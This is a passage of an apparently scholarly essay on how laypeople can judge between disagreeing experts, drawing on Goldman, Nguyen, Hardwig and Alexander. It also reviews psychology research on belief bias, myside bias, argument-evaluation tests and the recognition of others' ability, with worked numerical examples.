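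Suppose that when two doctors disagree, the one who leaves fewer objections unanswered is right 80% of the time. A layperson can then be 80% confident in that doctor. If the worse doctors learn to reply to every objection, the figure falls towards 50%, and counting unanswered objections no longer helps her choose. If they practise their delivery more than the better doctors do, the figure could fall below 50%, and she should trust the less fluent doctor. She can't tell which of these situations she is in just by listening.

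The inference therefore holds only for signs that an incompetent arguer would find hard to fake. Burke can ask Ames how many months longer patients lived on the new drug, and which journal reported the figure. If Ames talks about tumour size again, she has not answered. If she invents a figure, Nadia can look it up. Such signs are harder to fake because they depend on what Goldman calls exoteric statements, which a novice can check. But Nadia needs some reasoning ability to use them, since she has to notice that tumour size does not answer a question about survival.

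### Asking more doctors

Nadia could ask other oncologists and side with the majority. How much this helps depends on how they came to agree. Suppose each oncologist is right 70% of the time on questions like hers, and she starts out undecided. If one doctor favours the standard treatment, she should be 70% confident in it. If a second doctor reaches the same view independently, her confidence should rise to about 84%. But if the second doctor always repeats the first one's view, she should stay at 70%.

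Goldman proves a more general version. Let H be the claim that the standard treatment is better, and let X and Y be two doctors who believe it. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A doctor who agrees with a colleague 80% of the time, whether the colleague is right or wrong, fails this condition, so their agreement is no evidence that the colleague is right. If a doctor instead agrees 90% of the time when the colleague is right and 60% of the time when the colleague is wrong, their agreement would raise Nadia's confidence in the colleague's view from 70% to about 78%.

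A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If ten oncologists favour the new drug only because one professor does, they count as one opinion. Two independent doctors on the other side should then leave Nadia 70% confident in the standard treatment. She can partly check independence by asking whether a doctor examined her scans before hearing the others' opinions. Someone who heard the first doctor's reasons and looked hard for flaws in them also adds evidence.

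Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions can carry weight even when they are not independent and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, if we drop the assumption above that the professor's accuracy is known. If Nadia doesn't know how good he is, ten oncologists' decision to follow him is some evidence that he is good, as long as oncologists choose whom to follow partly on merit. It would still be much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

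Credentials are appraisals by third parties. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement among experts, because a medical board certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. Credentials help Nadia avoid outright quacks, but they don't help her choose between Ames and Burke, who both have them. They also wouldn't reveal an error that the whole profession shares.

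### Interests and past results

Nadia may find it easier to learn who pays the doctors than whether their arguments are sound. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the evidence for the new drug comes only from its manufacturer, Nadia can infer little from the lack of an unfavourable conclusion, because company-sponsored studies rarely reached one. The difference doesn't prove that the money distorted the conclusions, since companies may mostly fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Nadia also can't use financial interests to decide between the doctors if both have them, for instance if Burke's hospital earns more from the standard treatment. A bias that affects a whole field is even harder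 for a novice to detect.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence available to a novice. A novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be easy for anyone to check later. Only someone who knows astronomy can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there will be able to tell on the day. A novice who sees someone make many such predictions correctly can infer that this person has knowledge or methods that others lack. If verified experts then train or recommend others, the novice has some reason to trust those people too.

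Track records are harder to use in Nadia's case. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, so she needs to compare the doctors' results over many patients. Suppose that 12 of Ames's last 20 patients were alive after two years, compared with 10 of Burke's. That difference could easily be due to chance. Burke may also treat sicker people, which would make his results look worse. A large randomised trial would avoid these problems, but Nadia would then need someone to tell her whether the trial was a good one. Often nobody can provide a track record. Goldman points out that a juror can't investigate the histories of rival expert witnesses.

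*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves. It also doubts that assessing the experts will reliably take novices from doubt to a better justified judgment. Goldman shows that novices can sometimes have good evidence, which is enough to answer a complete sceptic, but he does not claim that they usually have it.

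### The regress

The sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. Nadia can rationally prefer Burke only if she has good reason to think that he is more likely to be right.
2. That reason has to come either from her own assessment of Burke or from someone else's.
3. Assessing Burke herself requires medical ability, which she lacks.
4. Relying on someone else's assessment requires good reason to trust that person as a judge of doctors, and Nadia faces the same two options again.
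5. Therefore, however many people she asks, she never reaches a good reason.

Nadia may also be unable to tell that she has chosen badly, because recognising a bad doctor takes the same ability as choosing a good one. Experiments can measure how often this happens.

Laypeople can assess a doctor in some ways without medical ability. They can check whether patients survived, or notice that the doctor has dodged a question. A chain of recommendations can therefore end in something they can check. They can also discover their own mistakes when results come back, even if they could not see them at the time.

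Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018) discusses a stronger version, which the philosopher Michael Cholbi applies to moral advice. Cholbi argues that only people without moral expertise need moral advice, and that they can't identify anyone qualified to give it, so moral advice is never useful. Nguyen replies that most people are neither complete novices nor experts with nothing to learn. If a man always ends up agreeing with a friend, but takes a month to reach conclusions that she reaches in moments, he has good reason to defer to her in an emergency.

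Someone with partial ability can even recognise that another person is more able. In one of Nguyen's examples, a student has an adviser who keeps challenging his views with new arguments. After thinking them over, the student usually finds them better than his own, so he concludes that the adviser is more expert. He could never reach that conclusion if he could judge others only by whether they agreed with him. He has to recognise a good argument that he could not have produced, which debate also requires of a judge.

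The student's own judgement still has to be right more often than not, or he will admire the wrong adviser. Nobody can completely avoid relying on their own judgement. Christensen (2018) observes in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* that people often have to judge their own epistemic performance. If Nadia had to verify her judgement independently before using it, Ames and Burke would have to as well, and none of them could start.

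### Subjects with no independent test

Nguyen distinguishes subjects by whether outsiders can test the experts. In "obvious" subjects, outsiders can see whether the experts succeed. A driver knows whether the mechanic has fixed the car, and people who can't follow the calculations in aeronautical engineering can see that planes rarely crash. In "subtle" subjects, outsiders can't tell good work from bad. Nguyen says he could not distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

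Outsiders can sometimes test a subtle subject through an obvious one. Most people can't assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. Nguyen calls a subtle subject with no such link a cognitive island, where only people with expertise can identify the experts. His likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics, and he suggests that philosophy may be another.

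In most of medicine, a layperson can check experts' claims against whether patients recover or die. But if two experts agreed about how long patients live on each treatment and disagreed about whether four extra months are worth severe side effects, a layperson could not use survival figures to tell who was right.

On an island, people who start out wrong can get worse by seeking advice. Nguyen's example is a racist who chooses a more fanatical racist as his moral adviser, because that person's judgements seem perceptive to him. The adviser confirms his views and makes them more extreme, and the racist then uses those views to choose whom to trust next. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Someone who is neither lazy nor malicious could fall into one while conscientiously checking his opinions against those of people he respects.

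People on an island also can't settle a dispute by appealing to experts whom everyone accepts. Nguyen credits this point to Sarah McGrath, who notes that moral vision has no equivalent of an eye exam. For the same reason, nobody can measure judges' accuracy on such questions in a way that all sides would accept.

One proposed remedy is to stop filtering sources and let everyone have some influence. Bert Baumgaertner tested this in computer models. According to Nguyen, the remedy improved beliefs only when the models assumed that confident people are more often right. Without that assumption, it promoted whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly. Nguyen admits that there may be no perfect islands, but some subjects could come close for a while. High-end finance perhaps did before the mortgage crash, when outsiders found it very hard to check.

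### Deferring to an expert

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can rationally believe something without any evidence for it if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Nadia may know nothing about how tumours respond to drugs, and may be unable to understand the research even if someone explains it. But if she has good reason to think that Burke has studied the question carefully and at length, she has good reason to believe what he says about it.

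Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. He rejects Kant's advice to think for oneself as a romantic ideal, because anyone who relied only on their own inquiries would end up with crude and untested beliefs. People may lack the ability as well as the time to gather the evidence themselves. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never obtain the evidence for relativity, however hard he tried.

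This explains why Nadia should not diagnose herself, but not which doctor she should believe. Hardwig admits that choosing between conflicting medical opinions can be an excruciating practical problem, and that asking the right questions would let him expose only the more obvious quacks. He still maintains that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. The philosopher Mizrahi thinks this has to be tested, because people are warranted in treating an expert's judgement as evidence only if experts are significantly more likely to be right than novices. He cites the failures of pundits and analysts before the Brexit vote as a reason to doubt that they are. If a field's experts do no better than novices, Hardwig's argument gives no reason to defer to them.

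Goldman objects to Hardwig's description of a layperson's trust as blind. Nadia may not share Burke's reasons, but the five kinds of evidence can give her reasons of her own to think his are better than Ames's. Levy (2025) likewise denies the accusation that his view requires uncritical deference to apparent experts.

Deference also has a downside for everyone else. Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, distinguishes two ways of forming beliefs. One is to believe what is most probably true on all the evidence, including other people's opinions. The other is to rely only on objective evidence and argument, even if the resulting beliefs are less likely to be true. Nadia should do the first, because she wants to survive. But if all the oncologists did the same and deferred to one another, their agreement would be little better evidence than a single opinion,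 so she is better off if they think for themselves.

### Refusing to be persuaded

Some people can follow arguments well enough to be convinced by them, but not well enough to tell which ones are sound. The blogger Scott Alexander describes this happening to him in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds, each time convinced by whichever side he had read last.

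He escaped by reading other unorthodox historians, who explained Noah's Flood by the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. Each explanation seemed convincing, but if only one of the four could be right, he had been wrongly convinced at least three times. He learned that he was gullible about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors and ignore arguments against them, even ones he could not answer.

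Alexander defends this as correct reasoning about probability. If false arguments seem as convincing to him as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that its conclusion is true, and he should keep the opinion he had before. Philosophers would call his history of being fooled higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well he has reasoned rather than about the subject itself. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts such evidence with an updated weather forecast, which can require people to change their minds without suggesting that they reasoned badly.

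Suppose Alexander hears 100 arguments for unorthodox claims, of which 5 are sound, and finds all of them convincing. If he accepts them all, he will be wrong 95 times, and if he ignores them all, he will be wrong 5 times. Now suppose instead that he finds 90% of the sound arguments convincing and 45% of the unsound ones. An argument that convinces him then has a nearly 10% chance of being sound, up from 5%. He should still disbelieve its conclusion, but he would be wrong to ignore it completely. Alexander says he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument is right, which makes sense only if he cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones at all.

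The drawback of the policy is that a sound argument has no more effect on him than an unsound one. In Nadia's case, this could be fatal. Suppose a stranger tells her that the new drug reacts fatally with her heart medicine, and she estimates a 5% chance that he is right. She has good reason not to believe him, but she should still call a pharmacist. Someone who cannot evaluate an argument can often have it checked, and the higher the stakes, the less probable the argument's conclusion needs to be for a check to be worthwhile.

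Ignoring arguments also protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander points out that in some circles, it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. He concedes that people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or believers in homeopathy, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases, apart from notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but he thinks that for most people taking ideas seriously is nearly always the wrong strategy. Some critics accept the policy of ignoring arguments for narrow subjects such as ancient history but object to applying it more widely. A judge who applied it to every debate would keep their original opinion even when an honest debater presented a sound argument.

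## Tests of how well individuals evaluate arguments

Alexander could only guess how often unsound arguments had convinced him, but psychologists can measure how often such arguments convince people by giving them arguments whose quality is already known. The simplest are syllogisms, which consist of two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were, so a valid syllogism can have false premises. Logic determines which syllogisms are valid, so researchers don't have to rely on experts for the right answers.

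### Logic against belief

Many people accept the syllogism "all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers" because they know the conclusion is true, as Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) note in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would show that all dogs are cats, because all cats have tails and all dogs have tails. Psychologists call the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions belief bias.

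Experimenters use four kinds of syllogism to separate the effects of logic and belief. The examples below follow the design of an early experiment by Evans and colleagues, with slightly simpler wording.

| Kind | Premises | Conclusion | Share accepted as valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
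| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

In the first syllogism, no cigarettes are cheap but some addictive things are, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. In the second, which has the same form, nothing addictive is cheap but some cigarettes are, so some cigarettes are not addictive. The second conclusion is false in the real world, but only because the premise that nothing addictive is cheap is also false.

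The third is invalid because its conclusion can be false when both premises are true. This would happen if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes were not addictive, since every addictive thing would then be a cigarette. The fourth is also invalid. If all cigarettes were expensive and addictive, and some cheap sweets were addictive too, both premises would be true, but there would be no cigarettes that were not addictive.

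People accepted valid and invalid syllogisms equally often when they believed the conclusion, but accepted 46% of the valid ones and 8% of the invalid ones when they didn't. For about three decades, most psychologists took results like these to show that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve. One explanation was that people look for counterexamples only when they don't believe the conclusion, and otherwise accept it without checking.

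### Discrimination and response bias

Judges can make mistakes because they discriminate poorly between sound and unsound arguments, or because of response bias, a general readiness or reluctance to accept arguments. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that a judge forms an impression of each argument's strength and accepts the argument if that impression exceeds some cutoff. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the judge's average impressions of sound and unsound arguments, in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the judge puts the cutoff.

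Trippas and colleagues give an example of two people who are equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones (d′ = 1). The strict person accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, while the lenient person accepts 84% and 50%. The difference between the two rates is 24 percentage points for the strict person and 34 for the lenient one, so the lenient person seems to reason better. However, d′ is calculated by converting each rate into a position on the bell curve before subtracting. The strict person's rates are 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lenient person's are one standard deviation above the mean and at the mean, so the difference is 1 for both.

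Earlier research on belief bias had mostly subtracted the raw rates, so Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 participants had rated syllogisms on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". Discrimination was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and their uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. In the cigarette experiment, the same formula gives 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones. Belief therefore seemed to affect discrimination in that experiment, but the difference nearly disappears across all the studies.

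Discrimination was also low for both kinds of conclusion. With a cutoff halfway between sound and unsound arguments, discrimination values of 0.62 and 0.67 would mean that people judge about 62% and 63% of syllogisms correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

Trippas and colleagues also had 125 online participants choose between syllogisms, so that a general readiness to accept arguments could not affect the results. The syllogisms used letters, so participants had no opinion about the conclusions. Participants picked the valid syllogism 64% of the time when it was paired with an invalid one, and 38% of the time when it was the only valid one among four, compared with 25% for guessing. A debate judge also has to choose between arguments, so general strictness or leniency should matter less in a debate than when someone judges a single argument.

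### Judges who accept what they already believe

If belief mainly moves the cutoff, judges who favour conclusions they already hold can still tell good arguments from bad ones, but they accept weaker arguments for those conclusions. Suppose a judge's discrimination is 0.65, and believing a conclusion makes every argument for it seem 1.15 standard deviations stronger. With a suitably strict cutoff, the judge would accept 82% of the sound arguments and 60% of the unsound ones for conclusions they believe, compared with 40% and 18% for conclusions they disbelieve. The judge would therefore accept unsound arguments for their own view more often than sound arguments against it.

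If a judge hears a sound argument on one side and an unsound one on the other, and picks whichever seems stronger, they would pick the sound argument 68% of the time without the bias. With it, they would be right 90% of the time when their prior belief is true and 36% of the time when it is false. Overall accuracy would be 63% if such beliefs are true half the time, but 79% if they are true 80% of the time. So relying on prior belief is often sensible, and reduces accuracy mainly on questions where the judge's opinion is a poor guide, which are also the questions where a judge most needs help from a debate.

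The average across the 22 studies also doesn't show how people differ. In one of the studies, 182 participants had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if 100 workers take 100 days to make 100 widgets, how long do 5 workers take to make 5? Each worker makes one widget in 100 days, so the answer is 100 days, not the tempting 5. Trippas and colleagues compared the 111 people who solved at least one puzzle with the 71 who solved none. The last two columns below convert d′ into accuracy with an unbiased cutoff.

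| Group | d′, believable | d′, unbelievable | Accuracy, believable | Accuracy, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one puzzle | 0.91 | 1.38 | 68% | 75% |
| Solved none | 0.55 | 0.49 | 61% | 60% |

The people who solved a puzzle did better whether or not they believed the conclusion, but their advantage was smaller when they believed it. They may have looked for counterexamples mainly when a conclusion seemed wrong. If so, an able judge could still be careless with an argument for something they already believe. Trippas and colleagues call these results "far from clear cut". The puzzles also test care as well as skill.

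A test of reasoning can also mislead when the logically correct answers match what people already believe. In *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave 24 syllogisms to 45 people aged 60 to 78 and 48 people aged 18 to 25. When logic and belief agreed, the older group was right 96% of the time and the younger group 87%. When they conflicted, the older group was right only 22% of the time and the younger group 83%. Someone who ignored logic and judged each conclusion by whether it was believable would score 100% on the first kind of item and 0% on the second. A test without conflicting items would have ranked the older group higher.

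Ding and colleagues also measured working memory, by asking participants to remember words while checking sums. Differences in working memory helped explain the age difference only on the conflicting items, presumably because people have to keep the premises in mind while resisting an answer that feels right. The age groups also differed in education, and adjusting for this reduced the age difference on those items, though it remained large. The results do not show that age alone was responsible.

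### Tests with everyday arguments

Most everyday arguments offer incomplete support for their conclusions, so a test has to measure how well people judge an argument's quality rather than its validity. One method is to have people rate fallacies, as Marin and colleagues did in their Finnish study. Their participants recognised personal attacks most easily, rating them 1.71 out of 5 on average. They were most lenient towards slippery slopes (2.67) and arguments that treat a lack of evidence as proof (2.61).

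This method does not separate discrimination from strictness. Marin and colleagues mixed 20 strong arguments in with the 50 fallacies as filler but scored people only on the fallacies, so someone who gave every argument the lowest rating would get a perfect score.

The test described in *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies* avoids part of this problem because 6 of its 18 arguments are sound, so students could not do well just by being suspicious. The 323 students, most of them training to be teachers, had to say whether each argument was convincing and give a reason. They got credit only if the verdict was right and the reason concerned the quality of the argument. A reason such as "I do not think it is" didn't count. The share of students who got credit ranged from 11% to 50% across all 18 arguments and from 12% to 50% across the sound ones.

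Many students also had trouble identifying the parts of an argument. In another section of the test, they had to sort five statements into a claim, its support and a rebuttal, and on most items they earned less than a third of the available points. A judge who mistakes the support for the claim may then evaluate the wrong statement. The same paper cites an earlier study in which about a quarter of university students could not correctly recall the claim of an argument they had just read.

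The Argument Evaluation Test, which Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced in 1997, deals with prior opinion more directly. People first say how far they agree with various claims. Later they read short fictional dialogues about the same claims and rate how strong a particular reply is. Suppose that a speaker wants to ban cars from a city centre because shops in another city gained customers after a ban. A critic answers that the other city also opened a tram line that year. The speaker could reply that shops gained customers in three more cities that banned cars and built no trams, which is a strong reply. Replying that motorists are selfish would be weak. (This dialogue is invented.)

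The scoring compares each person's ratings with those of experts, and estimates how much the ratings depend on argument quality and how much on the person's own opinion. Here is a simplified example with two people and four replies:

| Reply | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, supports the rater's opinion | 4 | 4 |
| Strong, opposes it | 3 | 2 |
| Weak, supports it | 2 | 3 |
| Weak, opposes it | 1 | 1 |

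Ana and Ben both give an average rating of 2.5, so neither is stricter. But Ana rates strong replies two points higher than weak ones, while Ben rates them only one point higher. Ana adds one point when a reply agrees with her, and Ben adds two. Ana would score higher on the test because her ratings follow quality more closely once the effect of agreement is removed. The test still depends on the experts being right about which replies are strong, whereas anyone can check the answer to a syllogism.

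### How well ability predicts evaluation

Stanovich and West found that people with higher cognitive ability followed argument quality more closely on this test, as did people who were more willing to reconsider their views. Marin and colleagues did not give an intelligence test, but they measured scientific reasoning and cognitive reflection, which are both close to reasoning ability. The scientific reasoning measure included questions on control groups and on whether a correlation shows a cause. People who scored higher on either measure tended to give fallacies lower ratings, with correlations of −0.39 for scientific reasoning and −0.29 for cognitive reflection. Actively open-minded thinking, a disposition, predicted the ratings about as well as scientific reasoning did, at −0.38.

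If ability correlates 0.4 with evaluation scores, a judge one standard deviation above the average in ability would score 0.8 standard deviations higher, on average, than a judge one standard deviation below it. But individual scores vary so much that the less able judge would get the higher score in about 27% of such pairs. Among the Finns, a difference of two standard deviations in scientific reasoning went with a difference of about 0.29 points in the average rating of fallacies, on a scale from 1 to 5.

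The true relationship may be stronger, because short tests measure ability imprecisely. The eight scientific reasoning questions had a reliability of only 0.55, where 1 means the items rank people with perfect consistency. A standard correction for this would raise the correlation from 0.39 to about 0.53. But the questions partly test knowledge of scientific method, so some of the correlation may reflect that knowledge rather than reasoning ability.

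Familiarity with the rules of argument predicted much less. Finns who said they knew the rules better rated fallacies slightly lower, but this difference almost disappeared once Marin and colleagues accounted for thinking styles and scientific reasoning. Participants reported their own familiarity, so this result doesn't show that training is useless.

The evidence on verbal ability is much weaker. In *Verbal Ability, Argument Order, and Attitude Formation*, 32 students read four arguments for and four against compulsory voting, and the same number for and against genetic engineering. Each student read the supporting arguments first on one topic and last on the other. Students with low scores in vocabulary and reading comprehension moved towards the side they had read last. The order of the arguments altered their change in attitude by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with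 close to zero for students with high scores. How much students enjoyed thinking did not have a similar effect.

The study measured changes in opinion and had no right answers, so it can't show who judged more accurately. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because there were only 32 students.

Skill at evaluating arguments seems to carry over from one argument to another to some extent. Finns who fell for one type of fallacy tended to fall for others, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.56. The researchers who tested the university students expected to find separate skills for education, economics and sustainability, but found no evidence of them. They suggest that the students may have known too little about their own subjects for it to help, or that the arguments explained their technical terms well enough for outsiders. The second explanation would be encouraging for debate,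 since debaters can also explain their terms.

Other errors of judgment have less in common. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, reports that scores on tests of such biases correlate only moderately with cognitive ability and weakly with one another. A person who resists belief bias might still think a decision was good because it happened to turn out well, or continue a project because they have already spent money on it. Poor measurement partly explains the weak correlations between tests. One set of 15 tasks, with a single question for each, had a reliability of only 0.48. But researchers who used several questions per bias obtained reliable scores for most biases and still found no general factor. This fits the theoretical case for a separate threshold for each kind of question.

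Most participants in these studies were students or had been to university, including about 79% of the Finns. The general population varies more. The 2023 round of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, about a quarter scored at the lowest levels in literacy, and about a quarter in numeracy. People at these levels can understand short texts and do simple sums, but may struggle with problems that take several steps. About one in eight reached the top levels in literacy, which involve evaluating long, dense texts, and about one in seven reached the top levels in numeracy, which involve assessing statistical claims.

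Many arguments require these skills, which are distinct from reasoning ability. Presumably many adults in the bottom quarter could not follow the earlier argument about the two hospitals' death rates without help, whereas most participants in a study of university students could at least understand the numbers.

### Favouring one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate arguments more favourably when they support one's own opinion. It resembles belief bias, but it concerns opinions that people usually care about. Marin and colleagues found that people rated fallacies 2.63 on average when they supported their attitudes and 1.98 when they opposed them. This 0.65-point gap is more than twice the 0.29 points associated with a large difference in scientific reasoning.

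They also compared how attitudes and cognitive measures affected people's ratings of ten sets of fallacies, one for each side of the five topics. Attitudes mattered more in nine of the ten. On average, attitudes accounted for 21.0% of the differences between people's ratings, while thinking styles and scientific reasoning together accounted for another 7.4%. The exception was the set of arguments for nuclear power, where the figures were 3.9% and 16.4%.

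The comparison somewhat understates the role of ability, because the analysis counted attitudes first and so credited them with any differences that attitudes and ability could both explain. Each set also contained only five fallacies. When the researchers pooled all 50, half for and half against each proposal, people's preferences for one side largely cancelled out, and the cognitive measures accounted for 21% of the differences. So a person's opinion on the topic helps predict how they will rate one argument, but ability becomes more useful for predicting how they will do across many.

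Researchers disagree about whether ability also reduces myside bias. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed the research in 2013 and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. An able person may be better at evaluating arguments in general and still favour their own side as much as anyone else. Ana and Ben, by contrast, differed in their responses to both quality and agreement.

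Marin and colleagues' results give more reason to think that ability reduces bias towards one's own side. The researchers combined cognitive reflection, scientific reasoning, open-mindedness and low reliance on intuition into one score. On average, this score correlated −0.39 with ratings of fallacies on a person's own side and −0.11 with ratings of fallacies on the other side. By a rough calculation, people one standard deviation below average on this score would rate fallacies on their own side about 0.8 points higher than those on the other side, while people one standard deviation above average would show a smaller but still substantial difference of about 0.5 points.

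Some of this shrinkage may come from the rating scale. People already gave very low ratings to fallacies they disagreed with, so better reasoners had little room to rate them lower. A person who became stricter about everything would also show a smaller difference between the two sides, without becoming fairer. The combined score includes dispositions as well as ability, so the result doesn't clearly contradict the 2013 review.

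More worryingly, able people may use their ability to defend what they already think. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this by presenting a table of numbers as results for either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In an invented example, crime fell in 200 cities with a ban and rose in 80, while in cities without one it fell in 100 and rose in 20. Crime fell in a larger share of the cities without a ban (83%, compared with 71%), but the ban looks effective at first because 200 is much larger than 80 or 100.

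People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between political opponents was wider among numerate people than among others. Kahan calls this motivated numeracy. One explanation is that people accept their first impression when they like it and do the harder calculation only when they don't. Less numerate people can't do the calculation in either case.

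Attempts to replicate the result have been mixed, and some did not find a wider gap among numerate people. Marin and colleagues list other studies in which more reflective or scientifically skilled people were more biased, less biased, or no different. In their own data, people with higher combined scores gave lower ratings to fallacies on both sides, so there was no sign that able people used their skill only against their opponents.

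Even a wider gap would not prove that people's wishes distort their reasoning. Someone who has read a lot of good research on gun laws has reason to check a surprising table more carefully than an expected one, and numerate people may have read more of that research. Whatever the cause, choosing able judges should help separate good arguments from bad, but won't reliably stop those judges from favouring their own side.

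### Short arguments without an opponent

Most of the arguments in these tests are one to five sentences long. A judge can reread one in a few seconds, so the tests provide little evidence about people's ability to follow a dispute over many pages. The students who read eight arguments on each topic later recalled an average of fewer than three, even with headings to help. Memory may therefore limit judges more in a long debate than in a test.

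Test writers also choose the flaws in advance and give everyone the same ones, whereas a dishonest debater can put a flaw in the step that a particular judge is worst at checking.

An opponent could also help the judge. One fallacy Marin and colleagues used was the claim that legalising cannabis would lead many users of harder drugs to switch to it. Someone who accepted this when reading alone might reject it once an opponent asked for evidence that anyone had switched. Someone who rejected it alone might come to accept it after hearing a confident but irrelevant answer. The Argument Evaluation Test includes a critic and a reply, but participants can't ask questions or have their doubts answered, so we can't tell from their scores who would judge better with a debate than without one.

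## Experiments on people facing someone more able

Tests of individual judgement leave out the person making the argument. A judge facing a more able person can reach the right answer by recognising that the person reasons better and deferring to them, or by following their argument and seeing that it is right. Psychologists have mostly studied these two routes, recognition and persuasion, in separate experiments. The results on persuasion are more encouraging, at least for problems with a provable answer.

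### Recognising ability

*Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes *The good judge of intelligence*, a German experiment by Christoph Heine and colleagues on recognizing intelligence in others. The 198 participants watched 50 one-minute videos in which people read a weather report aloud, described a recent enjoyable experience, explained the word "symmetry" or took part in a short role play. After each video, they rated the person's intelligence on a five-point scale. The researchers had given the raters and the people in the videos the same three intelligence tests, so they could compare the ratings with test scores and see which raters were more accurate.

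More intelligent raters tended to be more accurate, as did raters who were better at reading emotions or more satisfied with their lives. Gender, empathy, openness and social curiosity did not predict accuracy. The association with intelligence was statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. It could still be weak, because with 198 raters a correlation of 0.14 is enough to reach significance. With a correlation of 0.14, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen raters would be the better judge about 54% of the time, and a correlation of 0.3 would raise this only to 60%.

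The accurate raters relied on how clearly people pronounced their words, what they said and the vocabulary they used. These cues work when strangers talk about the weather, but Goldman's warning about well-coached witnesses applies to these cues too. *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive* (2021) reports that people can also detect intelligence in live interactions.

The raters compared strangers with one another and didn't have to judge whether a stranger was more able than they were. Someone could rank all 50 people correctly and still place themselves too high in that ranking.

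### Seeing better answers and not noticing

In one experiment from Justin Kruger and David Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), students took a grammar test and estimated how well they had done. The bottom quarter scored around the 10th percentile but placed themselves around the 60th. Some weeks later, 17 of these students and 19 from the top quarter came back and marked five tests of widely varying quality that other students had filled in. The top scorers then raised their estimates of their own performance, which made those estimates more accurate. The low scorers marked the tests less accurately and did not lower their estimates of their own performance afterward.

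Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people need the same knowledge to recognise correct grammar as to produce it. The sceptic's regress argument about choosing doctors relied on a similar premise.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a judge marks tests of 20 true-or-false questions by comparing them with her own answers, 12 of which are right. A perfect test agrees with hers on 12 questions, and a test filled in by tossing a coin agrees on about 10. The perfect test is about 10 points better, but to her it looks only about 2 points better. She would give full marks only to a test that matched all her answers, including the eight wrong ones. A judge with 18 right answers would see a difference of about 8 points between the same two tests.

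Dunning later called the failure to recognise superior knowledge the Cassandra quandary, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. He and Jeremy Cone reported that people identify poor performers more easily than the best ones. That makes sense if a judge treats every answer that differs from her own as a mistake, because she will then misjudge people who know more than she does but not those who know less.

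Kruger and Dunning's work has attracted a lot of statistical criticism, mostly of their best-known graph, in which low scorers greatly overestimate themselves and high scorers slightly underestimate themselves. This pattern can appear even if low scorers have no special lack of insight. Suppose everyone puts themselves at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average is the 12.5th percentile, will overestimate themselves by about 52 points, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by about 22. Bad luck on the test adds to the effect, because some people in the bottom quarter are better than their scores suggest.

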